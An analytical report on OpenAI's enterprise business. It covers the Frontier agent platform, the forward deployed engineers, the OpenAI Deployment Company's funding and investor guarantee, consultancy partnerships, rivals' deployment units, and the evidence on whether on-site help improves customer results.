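In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that Frontier would be the layer governing all of a company's agents, and that employees would use those agents in a planned "superapp" (Dresser, 2026). OpenAI then released several products that made this division less clear.

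OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July, according to *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows* (Wheatley, 2026). In September it introduced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). By November, a ChatGPT Enterprise subscription covered ChatGPT Work, the coding agent Codex and a newer product called dots, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*.

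OpenAI Presence, a product for voice and chat agents, overlaps most closely with the complaints example. *Introducing OpenAI Presence* (OpenAI, 2026) announced it on 22 July. The customer sets the policies, decides which actions need approval and says when a person should take over. Before launch, the customer can test the agent in simulated conversations, and one of OpenAI's screenshots shows such a test for a new annual refund policy. A company that only wanted to automate its refunds might therefore choose Presence and not need a platform that manages all its agents.

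*OpenAI and AWS expand partnership at re:Invent* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 December, described another option for AWS customers, called Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI. The service, then in public preview, helps teams build agents that keep track of longer tasks. It serves a similar purpose to Frontier's execution layer.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI has merged Frontier into another product. In November, the product menu on OpenAI's website listed ChatGPT, Codex and Dots but not Frontier, which suggests that OpenAI was promoting Frontier less to ordinary visitors. But a platform for a small number of very large companies doesn't particularly need a place in that menu. Frontier's separate product page is better evidence of its status.

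#### Failures and security concerns

There is no well-documented public case of a security breach or a failed project on Frontier. This is only mildly reassuring, because few customers have described their use of it and companies rarely publicise failed software projects.

Most of the concerns outsiders have published are predictions made around the launch. Ellen Boehm, an executive at the digital security company Keyfactor, told VentureBeat that companies would still need to focus on the security and identity of their agents. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Frontier* warned that the platform could itself add complexity and might not provide the governance that large companies want. Mark Beccue, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that OpenAI had mostly sold to consumers and had yet to convince businesses that it could meet their standards for cost, security and reliability.

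His colleague Torsten Volk was more hopeful, and thought Frontier might help companies control agents that employees had created with desktop tools such as OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Both tools had been the subject of prominent security reports in the previous three weeks. Central control through a platform connected to the CRM, the billing system and the data warehouse makes a wrong permission easier to find, but it also means the mistake can do more damage.

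OpenAI says Frontier is aligned with several security standards, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001, which cover how a supplier protects its systems and customers' data. This would give the subscription company some confidence that its records were safe, but not that the agent had picked the right cancellation date.

### How far Frontier explains the hiring

OpenAI's own statements support a link between Frontier and the need for more people. In the launch announcement, OpenAI promised to pair forward deployed engineers with customers' teams and gave an example of their work, a project that sped up the investigation of failed hardware tests. On the day of the launch, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechTarget that Frontier was not yet a generally available packaged product and that the engineers would probably have to do "more bespoke" work to connect it to each customer's existing systems.

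If every new customer needs custom work, OpenAI will need more staff or more partners to sell Frontier widely. It was planning that wider release when the Financial Times reported that the company was recruiting ambassadors. Joe Park, who runs State Farm's technology, credited OpenAI's "deployment expertise" as well as the platform. His comment appeared in OpenAI's announcement, so it is an endorsement rather than an independent assessment, but it shows what OpenAI thought would appeal to other buyers.

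The link to Frontier explains the whole hiring plan less well. OpenAI set up its forward deployed engineering team in 2025, before Frontier was a public product. The same spokesperson told TechTarget that the company had been expanding its sales force, marketing teams and forward deployed engineers "for quite some time". Some of the hiring reported in March probably continued that growth.

Frontier is only one of the products that need these engineers. They also lead the deployment of Presence, together with selected outside firms, and OpenAI does not yet let customers set it up alone. OpenAI's London job advertisement asks engineers to deploy "frontier models in production", which means the company's most advanced models, not necessarily the Frontier platform. The engineers in the Japanese payments project were moving old software to newer technology, which a customer could need even without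 a system for managing agents.

The Decoder linked "much of this hiring" to Frontier, which could imply a large number of customers. As a rough calculation, if each Frontier customer needs four engineers at a time, which is only an assumption, the 140 people on the forward deployed engineering team in August could serve 35 customers. If half of the 3,500 planned recruits did the same work, OpenAI would need nearly 440 customers at once to keep them busy. The Decoder may also have had in mind the product engineers and salespeople who would build and sell the platform, but Frontier would have had to grow extremely quickly from its first six named customers to need that many people at customers' sites.

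OpenAI does not appear to have said that it was recruiting the ambassadors for Frontier, and the accounts of the March report do not show that it wanted them only for Frontier. The platform is probably one important source of work for them, alongside Presence, ChatGPT Enterprise and projects built directly on OpenAI's models. Some of that work may no longer go to OpenAI's own employees, since by November the engineers offered to Frontier customers came from the OpenAI Deployment Company.

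## Who employs and pays for the deployment staff

A business that wants hands-on help with OpenAI's tools may work with OpenAI's own engineers, the OpenAI Deployment Company or an outside consultancy, and sometimes with all three on one project. They do similar work on site, but their funding differs. OpenAI pays its own staff. Outside investors put up most of the Deployment Company's starting capital, while the consultancies fund their own teams and bill their clients.

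### OpenAI's own engineers

Colin Jarvis wants to keep his in-house team, which had about 140 people in August 2026, small enough to concentrate on learning from customers. In a job advertisement, OpenAI calls these customers "design partners", a term that usually means companies that help shape a product during development.

A small team suits that purpose. If ten insurers all wanted an agent to handle claim letters, the first two or three projects would probably teach OpenAI most of what it could learn from them, and the rest would keep engineers away from customers with less familiar problems. According to Ojstersek, OpenAI started the Deployment Company after its engineers noticed the same problems at many customers. That company can take on the repeat work and grow with demand.

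Suitable engineers are also hard to find. Jarvis told Md Nur in *Double-clicking on why forward deployed engineers will be key for agentic AI* that the job combines skills people usually develop separately, including deep technical ability, product judgement, and the patience to win over sceptical users. OpenAI has already promised some of its engineers to a new Applied AI Lab in Singapore, where they will work on public services, healthcare, finance and digital infrastructure.

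The two groups overlap. According to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from late July, some in-house engineers were to move temporarily to the Deployment Company to help it grow. The Deployment Company's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, also came from OpenAI. The summary says he led more than a hundred forward deployed engineers there for four years, which is hard to reconcile with Jarvis's account of a team that began with two people in 2025. The four years may be Fournier's whole time at OpenAI.

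### The OpenAI Deployment Company

#### Owners and starting capital

OpenAI launched the Deployment Company on 11 May as a separate business that it majority-owns and controls (OpenAI, 2026). Its partners are 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (companies that connect software from different suppliers). The American private equity firm TPG leads the group.

Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield are co-lead partners. The other founding partners are B Capital, the Spanish bank BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus and WCAS. The consultancies Bain & Company (a separate firm from Bain Capital), Capgemini and McKinsey also invested. That makes 15 names, so OpenAI apparently left four of the 19 partners out of its announcement.

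The company started with more than $4 billion to expand its operations and buy other firms. Most of the money came from outside investors, although some later articles attributed the whole sum to OpenAI. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times and Reuters, reported in April that outside investors would contribute $4 billion and OpenAI $500 million, with an option for OpenAI to add $1 billion later.

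The investors valued the business at $10 billion before they invested, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). If they hold ordinary shares, their $4 billion would have bought about 29 per cent of it. Quartz reported that OpenAI would keep super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares and would protect its control even if its stake shrank. The private equity investors get seats on the board, according to the industry publication Capacity.

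#### The return promised to investors

OpenAI has reportedly promised its outside backers a return of 17.5 per cent a year for five years. Axios described this as a guaranteed minimum and said the investors' profits are capped. OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither the return nor the cap, and the company does not appear to have published the contract.

On $4 billion, 17.5 per cent is $700 million a year. Over five years that comes to $3.5 billion if the investors receive the money annually. If the return builds up and compounds instead, the investors would be due about $9 billion at the end, including their original stake:

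$4 billion × 1.175⁵ ≈ $9.0 billion

The Deployment Company had about 200 people in August, so $700 million would be $3.5 million a year for each of them, on top of their pay. Customers are unlikely to pay that much for one engineer, so the company would have to become far larger, or OpenAI would have to cover the difference from other income, such as sales of its models. The burden will be lighter at first if the investors pay in gradually over the five years, as The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* (2026) described, because they would presumably earn the return only on what they had paid in.

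Peter McGoohan, a partner at the investor TPG, expects the market for AI services to eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to 赵. He has good reason to be optimistic, but TPG also negotiated a guarantee in case he is wrong.

The Next Web compared the arrangement to a loan fund and pointed out that OpenAI must make up the shortfall if the business does badly. It warned that regulators might eventually view the guarantee as a kind of debt. It also argued that the investors would take an unusually large share of the gains if the business did very well. That is hard to reconcile with the cap on their profits, since gains above the cap should go to OpenAI.

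In exchange, OpenAI gets access to possible customers. Its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, though The Next Web probably overstated this access when it called the companies that the private equity firms own a captive customer base. 赵 reported that in late July the Deployment Company was still choosing its first customers and planned to favour companies with a long relationship with OpenAI. The promised return also weakens the investors' motive to push their companies to buy, since TPG receives at least 17.5 per cent whether or not they do. As their owner, TPG would still gain if the engineers made those companies more profitable.

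BBVA is an investor in the Deployment Company as well as a customer of OpenAI's engineers, so its praise for their work deserves more caution than an ordinary customer's.

#### Tomoro and Northslope

At the launch, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to buy Tomoro, an AI consulting and engineering firm with about 150 forward deployed engineers and deployment specialists. Tomoro had built systems for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell.

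The Deployment Company's purchase of Tomoro still needed regulatory approval, and OpenAI expected it to close "in the coming months", although Axios wrote that day that the company had already bought Tomoro. The deal has probably closed since. Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised OpenAI on British competition and foreign investment rules, wrote in an undated notice that the acquisition "brought" about 150 people into the Deployment Company. The past tense is weak evidence, but the company could hardly have had 200 people by August without those 150.

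The Deployment Company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, in July. Northslope's founders came from Palantir, where the forward deployed engineer role began, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). The companies did not disclose the price, and the deal needed regulatory approval. Neither company appears to have announced that the deal has closed.

The size of Northslope is unclear. Axios reported that the purchase would bring the Deployment Company's total to "hundreds" of engineers. Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* that Northslope itself would add hundreds, but Dina was relying on the Axios story, so the Axios wording is the better guide. If Northslope had brought even 200 people in addition to Tomoro's 150, the Deployment Company would have had at least 350 in August, well above the 200 that Ojstersek reported.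 Dina and Ojstersek could both be right only if the Northslope engineers had not yet arrived.

#### What customers pay

OpenAI published no prices for the Deployment Company's work at launch, and none seem to have appeared since. Customers presumably pay something, as WinBuzzer (2026) described the engineers as a cost that the company sets against customer contracts and OpenAI's balance sheet. They might pay for time, a fixed price or a share of the savings, or get the engineers as part of a larger contract for models.

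The choice between billing for time and charging a fixed price determines who pays for delays. If three engineers each cost the customer $40,000 a month, a six-month project would cost $720,000. If it overran by three months, a customer paying for time would owe $1.08 million, while under a fixed price the Deployment Company would absorb the extra $360,000.

Jarvis told Md Nur that his in-house team works to broad acceptance criteria based on outcomes, so that it can change the design quickly if users dislike it. A contract could tie payment to the same criteria, but Jarvis didn't discuss his engineers' fees.

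On 1 December, OpenAI and AWS announced credits to help eligible AWS customers with the cost. They also announced joint engineering support for these customers, so Amazon's staff may do part of the work too.

### How many customers the engineers can serve

The August figures total about 340 people, with 140 at OpenAI and 200 at the Deployment Company. The true total could be slightly lower if engineers on temporary loan were counted in both figures. The number may well be higher now, because the Deployment Company intends to keep growing and Northslope may have joined it. No newer count seems to be public.

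According to 赵, Jarvis said a customer normally gets one to five forward deployed engineers for several months to several years. All 340 people could serve 68 customers at once if they worked in teams of five, or 340 if each worked alone. More than a million businesses use OpenAI's products, so even 340 customers would be only about one in 2,900.

The number is probably nearer the bottom of the range. The 340 include managers, and Tomoro's 150 include deployment specialists as well as engineers. If 270 of the 340 worked directly with customers in teams of three, they could serve 90 customers at a time, or 180 a year if projects lasted six months on average.

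The comparison with a million businesses exaggerates the shortage, because many of them are probably small firms that have a few ChatGPT accounts and would never need an engineer on site. OpenAI also has a Technical Success team, whose members each advise a group of customers. A fairer comparison is with the 2,000 or so businesses that the Deployment Company's partners sponsor. Giving each of them a team of three would take 6,000 engineers, nearly 18 times as many as OpenAI and the Deployment Company had in August.

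Most customers will therefore have to handle deployment themselves or hire someone else. OpenAI can help those who do it themselves by turning what its engineers learn into products that need less setup. Mahesh Kumar, marketing chief of the data company Acceldata, argued in TechRadar that suppliers should need fewer of these engineers as their products mature, and that heavy demand for them shows how much the products still lack. By that measure, OpenAI's products are not yet mature, since it still sends engineers to customers of Frontier and Presence.

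### The consultancies

#### What each firm does

On 23 February, OpenAI signed multi-year partnerships, called the Frontier Alliances, with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. According to TechInformed, Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told CNBC that OpenAI had turned to consultancies because they already knew the companies it wanted to reach, and also pointed to the scale of demand.

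In *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, Kahn (2026) described BCG and McKinsey mainly as advisers on strategy and on how a company organises its work. They help executives choose where to use agents and prepare their staff for the change. Accenture and Capgemini do more of the technical work of connecting Frontier to a company's data and software.

For the subscription company with two cancellation dates, McKinsey or BCG might get the finance and legal departments to agree on which date counts. Accenture or Capgemini might then connect the agent to the CRM, the ticketing tool and the payment system.

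The firms do not stick strictly to these roles. McKinsey's AI arm, QuantumBlack, integrates agents into clients' processes, and BCG's technology unit, BCG X, builds and deploys them. Accenture offers to work with a client from the first strategy through to long-term operation of the system, and also modernises the client's data systems. Capgemini brings experience of particular industries and technical skills in cloud computing, applications and data, and sets up the procedures a client needs to run agents consistently.

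Each firm pays for a dedicated practice group and trains teams to earn OpenAI certification. In return, OpenAI provides technical resources, information about its future products and access to its product and research teams. OpenAI's own forward deployed engineers work alongside the consultants. The announcement did not state any amounts or how the partners would divide a customer's fees.

The consultancies can supply far more people than OpenAI can. By February, Accenture had begun giving ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its staff. If 20,000 people received it and 2 per cent of them went on to deploy OpenAI's products for clients, that would be 400 people, more than OpenAI and the Deployment Company together had doing this work in August. But building a reliable agent is much harder than using ChatGPT at work, so fewer may be able to do the job today.

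Consultancies have advantages besides size. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, thinks that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are technically strong but lack direct access to boards and senior executives, and cannot discuss in depth how to transform a business. Zhao reported that OpenAI disputes this and says it often talks to boards about AI strategy. OpenAI has since put money into consultancies, which suggests that it sees some truth in the criticism.

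#### The partner network

That money is a $150 million investment in a wider OpenAI Partner Network, whose members, including BCG, Bain & Company and Accenture, help sell and deploy OpenAI's products. The network's head, Philip Larson, wrote in a post that it offers members funding, incentives and training for particular jobs, from the first talks with a customer to a secure system in production (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud*).

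The $150 million is small compared with the Deployment Company's $4 billion. At $300,000 a year each, it would pay for 500 engineers for one year. The network can reach many more customers than those engineers could serve only if partners spend their own money on staff, which they will do if they expect enough fees from the work.

#### New sales leaders

Dali Rajic became OpenAI's chief revenue officer on 24 August 2026. He had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a security company that Google bought for $32 billion earlier in the year. On 17 September, *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* (Forlini, 2026) reported Rajic's first major appointment, to a newly created post. McCarthy had joined SpaceX only in August, when it acquired the AI coding company Cursor.

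Rajic and McCarthy had worked together at the software company AppDynamics. An unnamed source told Forlini that Rajic also recruited two sales executives from the data company Snowflake. One of these new leaders, Jaime Patel, had run sales engineering, the technical side of selling, for large North American customers.

Other recruits work mainly with partners. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by June OpenAI had hired the leader of Google Cloud's worldwide partner programmes. Larson also came from Google Cloud, where he had run the partner network. Ignacio Guillen and Jason Adae joined from AWS, Guillen to direct sales through partners and Adae to build partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

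Brian Kane, another recruit from Google Cloud, now leads the OpenAI team that works with Google Cloud to sell to customers. Google's models compete with OpenAI's, but its cloud business can earn money from customers who prefer OpenAI.

#### Conflicts of interest

Several consultancies have more than one relationship with OpenAI. The table lists only those that OpenAI or press reports have named, and other firms may also belong to the partner network or have invested.

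| Consultancy | In the Frontier Alliances | Named as a Deployment Company investor | Named as a partner network member |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | Yes | No | Yes |
| McKinsey | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accenture | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capgemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bain & Company | No | Yes | Yes |

McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company have invested in a business that sells some of the same services they do. Axios suggested that the firms might learn more about OpenAI's plans and pass that knowledge on to their clients. More cynically, it suggested that OpenAI had persuaded them to help pay for a business that would replace them.

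The consultancies' investment looks more sensible given that the Deployment Company has only 200 people. It can take little work from firms of their size, and they would share in its profits if it grew. The 17.5 per cent guarantee may also cover them. Axios wrote that it covers the investors, without limiting it to private equity firms, while The Next Web mentioned only the private equity backers.

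The consultancies in the Frontier Alliances also partner with OpenAI's competitors Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS, Salesforce and ServiceNow, according to Constellation Research's *New tech, same enterprise playbook* (2026). Kahn expected tension with the software companies in particular, because the consultancies install those companies' products and would now recommend a platform that could replace them.

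Having many partners gives a consultancy less reason to favour any one of them, but a client who asks McKinsey to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic should know that McKinsey has invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company. The client could also ask for both companies' models to be tested on its own past cases, and compare the results with the consultants' recommendation.

OpenAI also takes a risk, because it shares information about future products with firms that also advise Anthropic's customers. Confidentiality agreements can stop consultants from passing on documents, but they are less effective at stopping them from using what they know when advising other clients.

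### How rivals organise the work

Anthropic's arrangement is the most similar. It formed a separate company, Ode, with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Ode has about 160 engineers and is part of a $1.5 billion joint venture. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report describing Ode's engineers working in teams of three at one customer, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers. If every customer had a team that size, Ode could serve about 53 at once.

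Like the Deployment Company, Ode started by buying a smaller firm, in its case Fractional AI, and plans to sell well beyond its investors' own companies. Anthropic also has an in-house Applied AI team and a partner programme. Goldman Sachs has invested in both Ode and the Deployment Company, and on launch day Axios described it as the only firm to have done so.

Google has relied more on other companies. In May, WinBuzzer contrasted the Deployment Company with Google's practice of selling Gemini Enterprise through resellers and platform partners. By June, Google was also turning to deployment engineers, according to Liang, but it is unclear how many it employs.

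Amazon's planned unit is much larger than OpenAI's, with $1 billion and thousands of engineers. Paying 3,000 engineers $300,000 a year each would cost $900 million in the first year, so Amazon probably either expects customers to cover much of the cost or plans to move existing employees into the unit. Microsoft announced a unit of 6,000 people, and TechRadar reported the unit's budget as both $2.5 billion and $3.5 billion.

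These headcounts are hard to compare because the companies may not be counting the same jobs. Kumar expects some of the new forward deployed engineers to do jobs that companies used to call field engineer, solution architect or technical consultant. Amazon and Microsoft already employ many people in such jobs, so each could form a large unit quickly while hiring fewer new engineers than the headcounts suggest.

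## Evidence that hands-on help works for customers

A company that pays for a deployment engineer needs to know how its project would have gone without one. The best way to find out would be to take many similar projects, assign engineers to a random half and compare the results, but nobody appears to have published such a study. The public evidence consists of a few success stories from OpenAI and its customers, plus research on related questions.

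### A credit-risk tool at BBVA

BBVA had spent months building an AI application to help analyse credit risk. An OpenAI engineer then helped the team redesign it and added agents that check other agents' output. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60 per cent to 80 per cent, according to Fran Martínez López, who leads risk transformation at the bank. The Wall Street Journal reported the case in late July 2026, according to a summary by 赵.

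Suppose the first set of agents gets 58 out of 100 cases right. If the checking agents catch half of the 42 errors and the system corrects those 21, the score rises to 79. But if the checkers also wrongly overturn five correct answers, the score is only 74. The engineer therefore has to test the checkers as well as the first set of agents.

BBVA's is the strongest case OpenAI's supporters can cite, because a named manager compared the new version with his own team's earlier attempt. But the case had no comparison group. The bank may have switched to a better model during the project, and the team might have improved the tool anyway. A fairer test would have given the team the same model and the same extra time without the engineer.

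The meaning of "accuracy" is also unclear. It could be the share of loan applications on which the tool agreed with an analyst, or the share of figures it copied correctly from a company's accounts. A score of 80 per cent would be poor for copying figures but might be respectable for a judgement that analysts often disagree on. With only 50 test cases, the new version's true accuracy could be between about 67 and 89 per cent. On any definition the tool gets one answer in five wrong, so analysts presumably have to check its work.

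BBVA, which calls itself a flagship client of OpenAI, has also invested in the Deployment Company. Customers whose projects failed are less likely to talk to reporters.

The bank was unusually well prepared, so its experience is harder to apply to other customers. OpenAI says the bank's employees created more than 2,900 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular jobs, in an earlier five-month period, including one for credit-risk analysts. A less experienced customer might learn more from an engineer but might have nobody to maintain the tool afterwards.

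### Chemical use at John Deere

OpenAI's *Forward deployed engineers bringing AI to enterprises* describes a project with the farm machinery maker John Deere to give farmers recommendations during the planting season. The team reviewed hundreds of real examples with experts, built evaluations to measure accuracy and used the results to improve the models. OpenAI wrote that John Deere then helped farmers cut chemical use by "up to 70%" and increased customer engagement.

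In an interview for OpenAI's *AI helps John Deere transform agriculture* (2025), the Deere executive Justin Rose credited the company's See & Spray system with up to 70 per cent less chemical use. The system uses 36 cameras and machine learning to find weeds and spray only those, while a conventional sprayer covers the whole field. Deere launched it in 2021, a year before ChatGPT and four years before OpenAI set up its forward deployed engineering team, so the reduction seems to come from a technology other than OpenAI's.

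OpenAI's models help farmers use the See & Spray sprayer more effectively. If a machine goes back to spraying the whole field, for example, AI can help work out whether the driver is going too fast or the cameras need cleaning. Suppose See & Spray halves chemical use wherever it works properly. A farmer who has it working on 800 of 1,000 acres saves 40 per cent overall. If better advice raises that to 900 acres, the saving rises by 5 percentage points to 45 per cent.

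"Up to" also describes the best result, which may be far from the typical one. John Deere (2025) reported an average reduction of nearly 50 per cent in the 2025 season, across more than five million acres. That figure covers only non-residual herbicides, which kill weeds that are already growing and do not stay active in the soil, so the reduction in all farm chemicals would be smaller.

Deere paid universities and other outside researchers to compare See & Spray with conventional spraying. In trials across seven states, soybean yields averaged 2 bushels an acre higher with See & Spray. But those trials tested the sprayer, and OpenAI has published no similar comparison for the recommendations and no figure for the increase in engagement. Deere has live data from hundreds of thousands of machines, so it could fairly easily send the recommendations to a random half of See & Spray owners and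 compare their chemical use with the other half's.

### Failed hardware tests

When it announced Frontier, OpenAI described a customer whose engineers spent nearly half their time finding out why hardware tests had failed. They searched logs, documents and code by hand, which took thousands of hours a year. OpenAI's agents now gather the same material, investigate each failure, and suggest the most likely cause and what to do next. Finding a cause now takes a few minutes instead of about four hours.

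How much time this saves depends on how often the agents are right, which OpenAI did not report. For example, if an answer takes five minutes and is right 70 per cent of the time, and an engineer does the old four-hour search whenever it is wrong, the average is 5 + 0.3 × 240 = 77 minutes. That would still be a large improvement, but it would cut the time to about a third, compared with about a fiftieth if every answer were right. The average would be longer if engineers sometimes believed a wrong answer and replaced a part that worked.

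OpenAI also wrote that millions of tests had failed. At four hours each, a million failures would take 4 million hours to investigate, so the engineers must have investigated only a small share of them or traced large groups of failures to the same cause. Agents might help the customer more by investigating the failures nobody had time for than by saving hours.

A model can plausibly search logs much faster than a person. But OpenAI did not name the customer, so outsiders cannot check the figures. It also did not report how much sooner the hardware was ready or whether the hardware had fewer faults.

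### Why company AI projects stall

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) looked at a much wider range of projects in *The GenAI Divide*, written for Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between January and June 2025, they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. Their headline claim was that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. BigDATAwire reported criticism of how heavily they relied on that claim.

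The underlying figures are more informative:

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95 per cent failure figure apparently includes the 40 per cent of organisations that never looked at a task-specific tool. A quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Success meant a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had noticed, so a modest gain could count as a failure.

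When the researchers asked what held projects back, people most often cited an unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about output quality. Users complained that the tools did not learn from feedback and needed too much background information each time. One corporate lawyer, whose firm had spent $50,000 on contract-analysis software, kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she could guide it until she got what she wanted.

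An engineer on site could deal with some of these problems, for example by connecting a tool to the records it lacks. Reluctant staff are harder to help, especially if they have already found something they prefer. The complaints date from early 2025, and agents have since become much better at keeping track of past work.

### Whether outside help raises the success rate

Challapally and colleagues also found that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for internal projects. Employees used the externally built tools nearly twice as much as the internally built ones.

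The authors warned that this finding does not prove causation, although it appears to strongly support hiring outside engineers. The outcomes were self-reported, and companies that choose a partner may already be better at buying technology or have a clearer problem to solve. "Partnership" also included buying an outside tool and developing it further with the vendor, which does not require an engineer on site. OpenAI's model most closely matches a separate category, in which an internal team and a vendor build a system together, but the authors had too little data to give a success rate for it.

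The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the table. If some projects succeed 67 per cent of the time and the rest 33 per cent, the overall rate must be between the two, yet only 25 per cent of pilots of task-specific tools succeeded. The authors probably used a looser definition of success for the comparison. They also recommended NANDA's own framework for connecting agents, so they had some interest in finding existing tools inadequate.

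They also found, less encouragingly for deployment engineers, that tools needing extensive customisation often stalled at the pilot stage, while successful ones tended to need little configuration. The customised tools may have stalled because they were used for harder jobs, but a customer with a simple problem should probably try a ready-made product first.

#### Experiments with other kinds of help

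Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran a randomised experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Every firm received access to advanced models, credits to pay for them and technical training. One group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general business practices, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

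The firms that studied the examples found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the control group and completed 12 per cent more tasks. They were also 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. Because both groups had the same tools and training, the examples probably caused these gains.

The result is evidence that the early part of a deployment engineer's job, choosing where to use AI, helps customers. However, the start-ups benefited from information alone, which costs far less than an engineer, and a young company can reorganise much faster than a bank.

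The gains were also largest among the most successful tenth of firms, and a few large gains can raise the average even if most firms gain nothing. For example, if ten start-ups would each have earned $10,000, and the examples helped one of them earn $100,000 but did nothing for the others, average revenue would still be 1.9 times as high.

Other experiments show that results depend on where a company uses AI and who uses it. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised tests on an online retail platform, where the effect on sales ranged from undetectable to 16.3 per cent, depending on how much AI added to what the retailer already did. Two of the researchers worked as consultants for the company during the project.

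*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a study at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in which researchers gave customer-service staff an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions. Weaker performers gained the most, and the researchers advised companies to let their best staff decide how to use it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a study in Kenya in which researchers gave small business owners an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 but could not show that it changed average revenues or profits.

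These differences suggest that good advice on where to use AI can be valuable. But the researchers did not test whether an outside engineer gives better advice than a company's own staff.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has designed a trial to test whether access to AI tools or support with implementation helps small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. No results appear to be public yet. The firms attend a half-day workshop, so even a clear result would reveal little about the effect of engineers who stay with a customer for months.

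### More activity than results

A company can easily count how many employees use AI or how much code they write with it, but those figures may bear little relation to what the company gains from AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the difference for more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the year before, to reduce the risk that the comparison group was also using AI.

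Developers using all the tools the researchers studied produced about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects. Their releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent. In four app marketplaces the researchers also studied, the number of new apps had grown, but their total use in the first three months had not.

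The researchers attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weight on each kind of work, shows the effect:

output = (½ × AI work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

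With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If both kinds of work start at 1, output is also 1. Raising AI work to 2.8, matching the proportional rise in commits, increases output only to 1.24, and unlimited AI work would increase it to no more than 1.26. If AI work rises to 2.8 and human work doubles, output reaches about 2.27.

This helps explain why a company might want deployment engineers even when a model can write most of the code. The engineers work with the customer's experts on the tests, permissions and approvals that can hold up a launch. But the study did not cover software that companies build for their own use, which many of these engineers work on. Demirer also suggested to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that a company could move its own developers from writing code to reviewing and releasing it.

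Some success stories about OpenAI's customers are mainly about rollout and use. OpenAI says its work with BBVA is expanding to 120,000 employees in 25 countries, and the software company ZenML's summary of an OpenAI talk reports 98 per cent adoption at the bank Morgan Stanley. Widespread use is a good sign, especially if it is voluntary, but it does not show how much better employees do their jobs. The accuracy of BBVA's credit tool and the time spent on failed hardware tests are closer to measures of results, but they do not show whether there were fewer bad loans or an earlier product launch.

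### Dependence on one supplier

A customer that builds its agents with OpenAI's engineers may find it hard to leave OpenAI. The technology chief of a financial company with $5 billion in revenue or assets told Challapally and colleagues that switching costs become "prohibitive" once a system has learned a company's workflows. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warned of a similar risk for companies that commit to a single AI provider too early.

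OpenAI points to Frontier's open standards, which should let a customer keep many of its connections to databases and applications if it changes models. The customer may still have to rewrite instructions that engineers tuned for OpenAI's models, and an agent's memories of past work may not transfer easily.

Colin Jarvis told Ojstersek that he aims to make his engineers obsolete. If he succeeds, customers will still depend on OpenAI's model, but not on its engineers. Customers can probably believe him, because OpenAI keeps earning from the model after the engineers leave.

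A customer can protect itself by owning its evaluations. If BBVA owned the test behind the 80 per cent score, for example, it could run a competitor's model on the same cases. If that model scored 78 per cent at half the price, the bank would have a realistic alternative, or at least a stronger position in its next negotiation with OpenAI.

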